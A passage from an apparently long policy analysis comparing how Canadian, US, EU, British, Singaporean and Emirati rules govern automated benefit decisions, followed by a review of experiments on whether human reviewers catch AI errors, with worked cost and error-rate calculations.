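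The department used an earlier questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists the maximum scores for that questionnaire, and the table shows the department's total for each area.

| Area | Points for the model | Maximum then | Maximum now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 2 | 27 | 22 |
| System | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 7 | 8 |
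| Impact | 9 | 42 | 52 |
| Data | 18 | 44 | 55 |
| Total | 30 | 126 | 169 |

The model scored 30 of 126 risk points, or 24%, which puts it in level I. It earned 29 of the 46 safeguard points, or 63%, too few for the deduction. Three more risk points would have put it in level II, where the department would have had to get an outside review and publish a notice that it was using the system.

Most of the 30 points come from the data questions, partly because the model uses personal information from several sources. The impact score is low because the department expected little or no effect on people's rights, health or finances. The department described the worst case as a person who should get a higher benefit but whose claim is labelled "no change". That person loses money they are owed. Officers will recalculate the claim if the person asks, but a level I system required no notice, so most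 people would have no reason to ask.

The department also rated the effects as reversible and brief. It justified this, and its ratings for rights and dignity, with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog, which is not evidence that the errors are small or brief. The low score may still be fair, because many errors would involve small sums, staff check a random selection of the "no change" cases, and people with urgent claims benefit if officers reach them sooner.

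The reported 90% accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. If it means 90% of the claims labelled "no change" really need none, closing 100,000 of them would leave 10,000 errors uncorrected, some in the claimant's favour and some not. If it means the model correctly labels 90% of the claims that need no change, it doesn't measure how many underpaid people the model misses.

None of the scored questions covered how many claims the model would handle, although one of the main dangers of automation is that an error can affect thousands of people. When asked what would happen without the system, the department answered that service would be slow or inefficient, which added two points to the risk score. The harm of a backlog therefore raised the score, even though it seems to be a reason to automate.

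### How a harmful system can score low

Because the questionnaire adds points together, low scores in other areas can offset a severe impact. In the current version, a system with the highest possible scores for both its decision and its impact gets 60 points from those two areas, which is 36% of the maximum and only enough for level II. It needs 27 more points from the other four areas to reach level III.

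A complex model that uses sensitive data will probably score points that a simple rule may not. Robodebt used arithmetic that anyone could follow, so it would have scored few points for its algorithm, however much harm it did. A ceiling like Sarker's would solve this, for example by placing any decision that could leave someone without an income in level III, regardless of the other answers.

The tool also has departments choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that never finds out whether its system disadvantages some group could therefore get a lower impact level than one that investigates and finds a problem. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be safer, since a department could then lower its score by finding out the answer.

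The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that Canadian departments fill in the form themselves, and that comparable tools in Dubai and Ghana also rely on self-assessment. Publication allows outsiders to check the answers, but practice has been uneven. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation draft, listed explanations, peer review and the timing of published assessments among the directive's challenges.

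Some important systems need no assessment. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 federal institutions but excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the national child benefit and collects taxes. It also excludes systems from before April 2020 unless a department has significantly changed them.

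Within those limits, the directive covers more than most rules do. It applies to software that estimates the chance of fraud, sorts applications by complexity or summarises a client's file, even if an officer makes the final decision. British officials and some American states use AI to select claims for checks but leave the decision to staff. In Canada, they would still need an assessment.

The guide excludes tasks that require no judgement from the directive. Examples are a chatbot that directs people to government websites, software that checks whether someone has filled in every mandatory field, and a program that applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age. These tasks are mostly safe, but a missing field can still delay a payment. Automated calculations are also excluded, and an agency might have described income averaging as a calculation. Averaging is better read as replacing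 a judgement about what someone earned in each fortnight, which would bring it under the directive.

The levels don't distinguish approvals from refusals either, although departments can make that distinction themselves. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a system that issues social insurance numbers, which people need to work and claim benefits. The software examines an applicant's documents and checks them against an official source. If they match, it issues the number almost immediately. It can't reject anyone, because an employee reviews every potential rejection. An applicant with a blurred passport scan has to wait for that review, but most others no longer need to visit an office.

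### The American test: is the output a principal basis?

The United States uses one category, "high-impact", instead of four levels. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which tells federal agencies how to manage AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including medical diagnosis and treatment and decisions about federal benefits, but an agency's chief AI officer can determine that a particular use is not.

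For high-impact uses, an agency must test the system before launch, assess its impact, monitor it and train the staff who work with it. The agency must give affected people a way to seek human review and appeal, where appropriate. It must provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. Agencies had until April 2026 to follow these practices or stop using the system.

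This is looser than Canada's rule for level III because it doesn't require a person to make the final decision. An agency could review a case after software has stopped the payment, unless another law forbids it.

The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system, but only if the officer finds in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. A waiver makes sense when switching off an emergency system would be more dangerous than running it untested. However, the same officer is responsible for promoting AI in the agency, so someone else would be better placed to judge whether an impediment is unacceptable.

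The phrase "principal basis" is open to dispute. Software that refuses a claim clearly meets the test, but software that flags a claim as suspicious may not, since the official can cite the bank statements as the real basis for a cut. The flag still affected the result if it led the official to examine those statements much more harshly. Canada avoids this problem by covering any system that assists a decision.

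The memorandum also binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't govern the tools that Michigan and Nevada use for food aid. Some states are writing their own rules. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) says Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are introducing inventories, impact assessments and human review, but warns that review can become "procedural theater".

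### Taking people out of low-risk work

Some American officials think that agencies already use too much human review. Ankur Saini, who oversees technology for several parts of the Department of Transportation, argues in FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* that if a person has to approve every step, "your human will always be your limiting factor". His example is the agency that regulates trucking, which carries out about 500,000 inspections a year in an industry with around 7 million drivers and believes that many fraudulent carriers escape detection. He says an agent could ask carriers for documents and take over other low-risk tasks.

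He has a point. If an agent sent one request a year for each driver and an employee took five minutes to approve each one, the approvals would take about 583,000 hours a year, or the work of more than 300 full-time employees. If an unnecessary request costs a carrier $50 of staff time, the cost rule would justify paying for that approval only if errors were very common.

The argument supports automating the request, but not what happens after it. A small carrier that misses an automated email could lose its permission to operate, and its drivers would lose their wages. Saini himself proposes handing over only "benign decisions" and accepts that government must be able to explain its decisions. The agency could let the agent send requests and reminders on its own and have an employee handle any carrier that doesn't reply.

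Other officials quoted by FedScoop reject the idea more broadly. Melody Bell of the Department of Energy said her organisation would "never take the human being out of the equation". Tiffany Swygert of the agency that runs Medicare said the agency would never replace humans because its work is too complex. Yet the agency's WISeR trial already lets software approve treatment without a person. The agency could keep its staff and still automate some of their tasks, so a promise never to replace people does not guarantee that someone will read a particular patient's request.

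### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore overstate Article 22 when they treat it as requiring human review of every such decision.

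The third exception matters most for public benefits. Germany's general law on administrative procedure, for example, allows a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits it and the official would have had no discretion. The second condition would exclude the kind of judgement that Australia's disability bill would let a computer make, but it would not stop a computer from applying a harsh rule to thousands of people.

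A deployer can't avoid Article 22 just by adding a human signature. European regulators' guidelines, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), rule out "fabricating human involvement" and require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. An Australian aged care assessor who can't alter the tool's result would not meet this requirement. A doctor who signs refusals at the speed reported at Cigna might have the authority, but would struggle to show that the review was more than a token gesture.

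The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the rule to scores in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's reading, neither company would have had to answer for an automated decision, because the lender could have said that a person made the choice.

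The same reasoning could apply to a welfare agency's risk score, particularly if another body produces it. An official draws strongly on the score when they cut payments largely because of a "high risk" rating, but not when they treat the rating as a reason to look at the lease. The case doesn't provide a way to measure this difference. Counting how often officials agree with the score isn't enough, because they should agree with a good score. The experiment described earlier, in which only one of two groups of officials sees the flag, would give a court better evidence.

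### The AI Act's list

The European Union's AI Act works mainly by listing uses. One entry classifies as high-risk any system that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services (Nowak, *AllotNet*, 2026). It also covers systems used to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Other entries cover the triage of emergency patients and the pricing of health insurance, but none mentions an insurer's refusal to pay a claim.

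A listed system is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and performs only a limited task. The Act gives four cases, including narrow procedural tasks and work that prepares for someone's assessment. Software that checks whether an application has all its attachments should qualify. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate aspects of their lives such as finances, health or behaviour. A model that ranks claimants by likelihood of error profiles them, so an agency can't exempt it as preparatory work.

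File summaries are harder to classify because they may determine the result of a claim even though they seem preparatory. For example, a language model that condenses 60 pages of medical reports for an official might omit the hospital stay that proves the claimant can't work. Canada's directive would require an assessment of such a tool, while a European agency might be able to argue that it is exempt.

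Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, guarding against automation bias and overriding or stopping them. It does not require a person to approve each decision. Two people must confirm a match from certain systems that identify people remotely, for instance by face, before anyone acts on it, but the Act has no similar rule for benefits. People who receive a harmful decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role in it. These duties were due to apply to benefit systems in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027, so for now the main safeguard is Article 22 of the GDPR.

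Charities mostly fall outside the benefits entry. Nowak points out that it covers a non-governmental organisation only when it acts on behalf of a public authority, though being refused food by an aid agency may do just as much harm. He follows the Act's obligations anyway in his model for allocating humanitarian aid. The software may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". He has trained the model only on an invented population, so its results don't show how real families would fare.

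The rule, though attractive, offers little protection when money is short. Nowak cites Togo's Novissi programme, which used phone data to find the poorest 29% of households and missed 53% of them. Among 1,000 households, that would be about 154 of the 290 that should have received help. If the programme had put those 154 households at the bottom of a queue, the money would have run out before anyone reached them, even though no software had rejected them. Ranking households in a queue is therefore a high-stakes decision whenever the budget covers only those at the top.

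### Britain reverses the default

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Article 22. A company or public body may now generally make significant decisions by machine alone if it informs people about them, lets them respond, and gives them a way to contest the result and get a person to intervene. Decisions that use sensitive information such as health data still need explicit consent, or a legal or contractual basis together with a substantial public interest.

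In effect, the Act replaces a restriction on automating decisions with review afterwards, on request. This works only if people ask. Suppose a lender automates 100,000 decisions and gets 2% wrong. If one in 20 of the people wrongly treated asks for a review, and the reviewer corrects every case, 1,900 of the 2,000 errors remain. The lender could find the faults behind those errors by also auditing a random sample, but the right to contest doesn't require it to.

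The change probably matters less for welfare than for private companies, because British social security law has allowed computers to make benefit decisions since 1998, as long as an official is responsible for their operation. The Department for Work and Pensions has promised that staff will decide the Universal Credit cases its new model selects, but this is a policy rather than a legal requirement, so a later minister could change it more easily.

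### Singapore starts with the task, the Emirates with a target

All of these rules cover decisions about a person, but an AI agent may take dozens of smaller actions before it reaches a decision, such as opening a record, changing an address and sending a form. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, covers these smaller actions. It recommends that deployers first choose tasks that suit an agent, considering whether its actions are reversible and whether it can change records or only read them. They should then limit its access to tools and data, and set points at which a person must approve its actions, especially high-stakes or irreversible ones.

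A benefits office following Singapore's framework might let an agent read tax records and draft letters, but require approval before it changes a bank account number. Canada's questionnaire would give the whole system a single impact level, which might be too strict for the letters and too lenient for the account number. However, Singapore's framework is voluntary and lets deployers decide what counts as high stakes. A deployer that bears little of the loss from a mistake may set the threshold too high.

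The United Arab Emirates has set a target for AI agents before settling which decisions are suitable for them. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that the planned agents are meant to analyse, decide and execute in real time without human intervention, and that the government will judge ministries partly on "speed of adoption". They call the plan reckless, citing examples such as Arkansas and Idaho, which replaced nurses with algorithms to assess how much home care disabled people needed. Some people with cerebral palsy or quadriplegia lost 20–50% of their care before courts intervened.

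The target of half of all services need not be dangerous, because a government could reach it with licence renewals, appointment bookings and certificates, and leave care assessments to nurses. The measure of success is more worrying, because a ministry that automates residency refusals in six months would score better on speed than one that spends two years testing. The figures would not show the people whose permits it wrongly refused. Adding the rate of wrong refusals to each ministry's score would at least give ministries a reason to look for these errors.

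### Three tasks under five rules

The rules differ most when software influences a decision without making it. The table compares how they would treat three tasks in a public benefits office.

| Rule | Summarising a file for an official | Flagging a claim for a check | Stopping a disability payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Covered, with the level set by the score | Covered, with the level set by the score | Covered, and a person decides at level III or IV |
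| US memorandum | High-impact if the summary is a principal basis for the decision | High-impact if the flag is a principal basis | Presumed high-impact, with oversight and appeals |
| GDPR Article 22 | Restricted if the official's part is only a formality | Restricted if officials draw strongly on the flag to cut payments | Restricted unless a law with safeguards allows it |
| EU AI Act | Possibly exempt as preparation | High-risk if it profiles claimants | High-risk, and someone must be able to intervene |
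| Britain's 2025 Act | Safeguards apply if nobody is meaningfully involved | Safeguards apply if nobody is meaningfully involved | Restricted because it uses health data |

Canada's directive covers the most decisions, and its questionnaire is the only one of these tests that scores reversibility. The AI Act is easier to apply because an agency can check whether its use is on a list, but it misses harmful uses that aren't listed. Article 22 of the GDPR adapts to new uses better than a list does, though a court may have to decide afterwards whether an effect was significant. A country still writing its rules, such as Australia, could use a list for the decisions that always need a person and a questionnaire for the rest.

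More importantly, none of the five sets a maximum error rate for a benefits system. Canada and the United States require testing, and the AI Act will require developers to state how accurate a high-risk system is, but an agency could satisfy any of the five with a system that is wrong in 10% of cases. The diabetic eye test had to meet a target for missed disease before it could work alone. A benefits agency could similarly test its software on a few thousand old files that independent officials have decided again, and publish separate error rates for approvals and refusals.

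The rules also don't require an agency to prove that its human reviewers catch errors. In Canada, a person must make the final decision when a level III system is used, whether that person would correct 60% of the system's mistakes or 5%. Under the cost rule, that difference can determine whether the review is worth paying for. A department could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by slipping files with known errors into their normal work.

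## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch an AI's errors

Many of the earlier examples assumed that a reviewer catches 60% of an AI's errors. Researchers can test this by giving people AI advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow the wrong advice. Most of the recent experiments involve doctors using language models, and they suggest that reviewers may catch fewer than 60% of errors.

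### Doctors who received wrong advice

The most direct test is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got unaltered advice, and the other half got advice with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

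Physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Both averages include the three cases in which everyone's advice was sound. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure their accuracy without AI. They were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI.

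Doctors also make some of the same mistakes as an AI without seeing its answer. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors carry out 260 voice consultations with virtual patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses throughout, but the doctors could see them in only some consultations. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Even if it is real, counting every match as automation bias would overstate the bias about threefold. The team includes the company that makes the assistant, but the team published its data and code.

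In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

The AI's sources helped the physicians accept good advice but also made bad advice more convincing. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and a physician who already found the AI's answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously. Still, an official who checks only that an AI's summary cites a real document could also accept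 a wrong answer because of its sources.

A reviewer may find it even harder to notice what an AI has left out, because a physician can recognise a dangerous drug on the page but has to think of a missing test independently. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), specialists rated thousands of possible actions in 100 cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Depending on the system, AI made potentially severe errors in 2.9–24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test.

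The same researchers ran a randomised study in which 101 American generalist physicians wrote treatment plans with and without AI. The plans were better with AI, but the physicians often left out its good recommendations. Including all of them would have raised the plans' scores above the AI's. The physicians' plans also scored lower than those of the leading models working alone.

Evidence from ordinary clinics is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports no detectable difference between doctors' notes on patients who had used the chatbot and those on patients who hadn't, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying its assessments. But the comparison didn't test what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

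### What has changed since the earlier studies

In the best-known earlier experiment, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly.

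| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. AI can still help radiologists in practice. In the MASAI trial, they found more cancers with AI, whose advice was presumably wrong much less than 30% of the time.

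Early trials of language models found little benefit for doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to a model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues later got better results by designing a system to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. Their 70 clinicians scored 82–85% with it and 75% without it. The AI alone scored 87%, not significantly different from the clinicians who used it.

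The doctors in the newer studies therefore benefit from AI but don't reliably improve on it. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments had found that combining people with AI tends to help when the people are better at the task and hurt when the AI is better. Medical Economics reports the resulting argument that adding a physician can worsen the outcome once AI is reliably better. That could apply to more tasks as models improve.

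### Bank and personnel staff who knew the AI could discriminate

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a loan or job. Some worked alone, some got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

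The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Those working alone slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference but did not reduce bias by nationality. The generic AI turned the preference for women into a preference for men and led to discrimination against Italians.

The reviewers often overrode the AI. Even when it rated one applicant two points higher than another, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They overrode it partly to suit their own preferences, so frequent overriding did not remove the AI's influence. A benefits agency therefore can't show that its oversight works just by reporting how often staff reject the software's recommendations.

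### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias gets stronger when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Explanations don't reliably help. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which visual explanations did not remove the harm done by biased AI advice. It also cites a study in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though some of the explanations contained errors.

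Time pressure makes checking harder. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, points out that reviewers often have many cases and are "on a tight schedule" (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). But more time isn't enough by itself. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes a case, hundreds of times longer than the average reported for Cigna's PxDx refusals, and planted errors still lowered their scores.

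People also stop looking for errors they almost never find. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* gives the example of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving test car killed in 2018. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision. In the Pakistani trial, the physicians who were given planted errors had them in half of their cases. An official reviewing an agent that is wrong 1% of the time might read a hundred files to find one error, and may well be less alert than those physicians.

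Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to catch errors. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who rely on a model for answers may not learn to list possible diagnoses themselves. Much of the support for this concern comes from opinion papers and surveys, so it is weaker than the evidence that people follow wrong advice. If the concern is right, the next generation of reviewers could catch fewer errors than reviewers tested this year.

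Disagreeing with the software can also be personally risky. Officials who override it have to explain why if they turn out to be wrong, but they can blame the software if they agreed with it. The professionals in the European study saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted.

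### When review creates more errors than it removes

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases and gets 99% right. If a reviewer catches half of the 100 errors but wrongly overturns 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions, review removes 50 errors and creates 198, so the total number of errors rises from 100 to 248.

If the agent were less accurate, and wrong in 10% of cases, the same reviewer would reduce errors overall, removing 500 and creating 180. By the test used for the aged care override, review at these rates reduces errors only if the agent is wrong in more than about 3.8% of cases. If an office keeps the same reviewers while its software improves, they could therefore eventually make its decisions less accurate.

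The dermatology study provides real figures for this comparison. Chanda and colleagues' published counts imply the following results for the 736 answers.

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (644) | 577 | 67 |
| AI wrong (92) | 31 | 61 |

If we treat the physicians as reviewers of the AI, they caught 34% of its errors but gave wrong answers to about 10% of the questions it had answered correctly. The AI alone would have scored 87.5%, about five percentage points more than the physicians who used it. The questions came from public medical tests that may have been in the model's training data, so it would probably do worse with real patients.

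Counting errors assumes that they are all equally harmful. Let G be the harm of an error that the reviewer creates, and let w again be the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. The earlier cost rule then becomes

p × q × H > c + d + (1 − p) × w × G

Suppose all 10,000 cases are recommendations to stop a disability payment, and the reviewer can only keep a payment going. If the agent wrongly stops a payment, the recipient suffers $3,000 of harm. If the reviewer wrongly keeps one going, the agency loses $200 before the next check. Each review costs $10.

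| Harm of an error the reviewer creates | Harm prevented | Harm created | Cost of review | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $150,000 | $594,000 | $100,000 | $544,000 loss |
| $200 | $150,000 | $39,600 | $100,000 | $10,400 gain |

Review is worthwhile in the second row even though it creates almost four times as many errors as it removes. Similarly, the second reader of DERM's skin cancer results sent many healthy people for another examination to catch a few cancers. An agency can make review more likely to be worthwhile by limiting what reviewers may change. If they can block a harmful action but can't start one, most of their mistakes will do little harm.

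### Can oversight rules make things worse?

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before use, according to BMJ Future Health (2026), although the FDA has made exceptions such as the diabetic eye test. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examines 41 policies and concludes that people generally can't provide the oversight required. He argues that such policies can do harm because the promise of a human check makes a faulty system seem acceptable, so an agency can adopt it without fixing it. When the system harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who approved the result.

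Green proposes replacing this with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency would need democratic approval. Australia's aged care tool might have failed the requirement to show that human oversight works, because its assessors can't change the results.

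Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a *Lancet* Viewpoint of June 2026, summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026), that human oversight of medical AI is more symbolic than substantive. They say clinicians lack the time to question the AI's output, and a single reviewer may not notice harms that fall on particular groups of patients. They propose giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that build and use them. The article is an argument rather than an experiment, but its liability proposal fits the earlier point that whoever can fix an error should pay for it.

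Human review may do more than catch errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness that human oversight can support. HIIG, a German research institute, argues from a study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. A loan officer can learn that an applicant's income fell because of an illness she has recovered from, and can explain a refusal to her. If someone is accountable for the decision, she also has a person to appeal to.

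These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't all require review before a decision is made. An official who answers the phone, explains the decision and can change it provides more accountability than one who approved it in two seconds. The argument for a conversation beforehand is strongest for decisions that would leave someone without an income. Green's conclusion is also too broad if it means that people can't oversee AI at all, because the dermatologists caught a third of the AI's errors. Catching that many could make review well worthwhile where the errors are very harmful.

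### Designs that might raise the catch rate

Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers do better when they decide before seeing the AI's answer, which should keep them from being drawn towards it. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians to give their opinion before or after seeing the AI's. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. However, the researchers did not plant any errors in the AI's answers. If an AI is usually right, being drawn towards it raises the average score, and deciding independently would help mainly in the cases where the AI is wrong.

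The AI's opinion must be independent too. When clinicians went first, the system was given their opinions before it produced its own. In a sample of cases, its answer included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the system went first. An office that wants two independent opinions should therefore have the person and the AI both finish before either is shown the other's.

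A warning about doubtful answers has better experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other, though the true effect could be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. They saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

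The traffic light partly relies on AI to check AI. Wu and colleagues found that models from different companies reviewed each other better than a model reviewed itself, provided a strong model came last. But if all the models make the same mistake, a green light could be as misleading as a supportive citation.

To estimate its reviewers' catch rate to within 10 percentage points, an office needs about 96 known errors. If an agent is wrong 1% of the time, the office would have to recheck about 9,600 ordinary files to find that many. Planting errors among normal files over several months takes less work, but someone would have to remove them before any decision takes effect. Airport security does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, although none of the trials described here tested that. The planted errors need to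 resemble real ones, including omissions, or the measured catch rate will be too high.

For their oversight to be meaningful, reviewers also need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene, according to a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*. The European professionals asked for guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions were right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing both and monitoring the results. These suggestions are sensible, but the experiment did not test them.

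None of these trials randomly assigned reviewers to heavier or lighter caseloads either. A rough calculation shows what an office might gain by reading fewer files. Suppose it has 167 hours to review 10,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong. It can spend one minute on every file or 20 minutes on each of 500. Assume that a one-minute check catches 10% of errors, a 20-minute check catches 80%, and each kind of check wrongly changes 2% of the correct decisions reviewed.

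| How the office uses the 167 hours | Errors in the files it reads | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 files, one minute each | 100 | 10 | 198 |
| 500 random files, 20 minutes each | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 500 high-risk files containing half the errors, 20 minutes each | 50 | 40 | 9 |

The random audit corrects fewer errors than the quick check of every file, but it makes far fewer correct decisions wrong and may reveal a fault that affects thousands of files. Reviewing high-risk files works best if the office can identify them that well. As with benefit claims, the office would still need to set aside some hours for random files.
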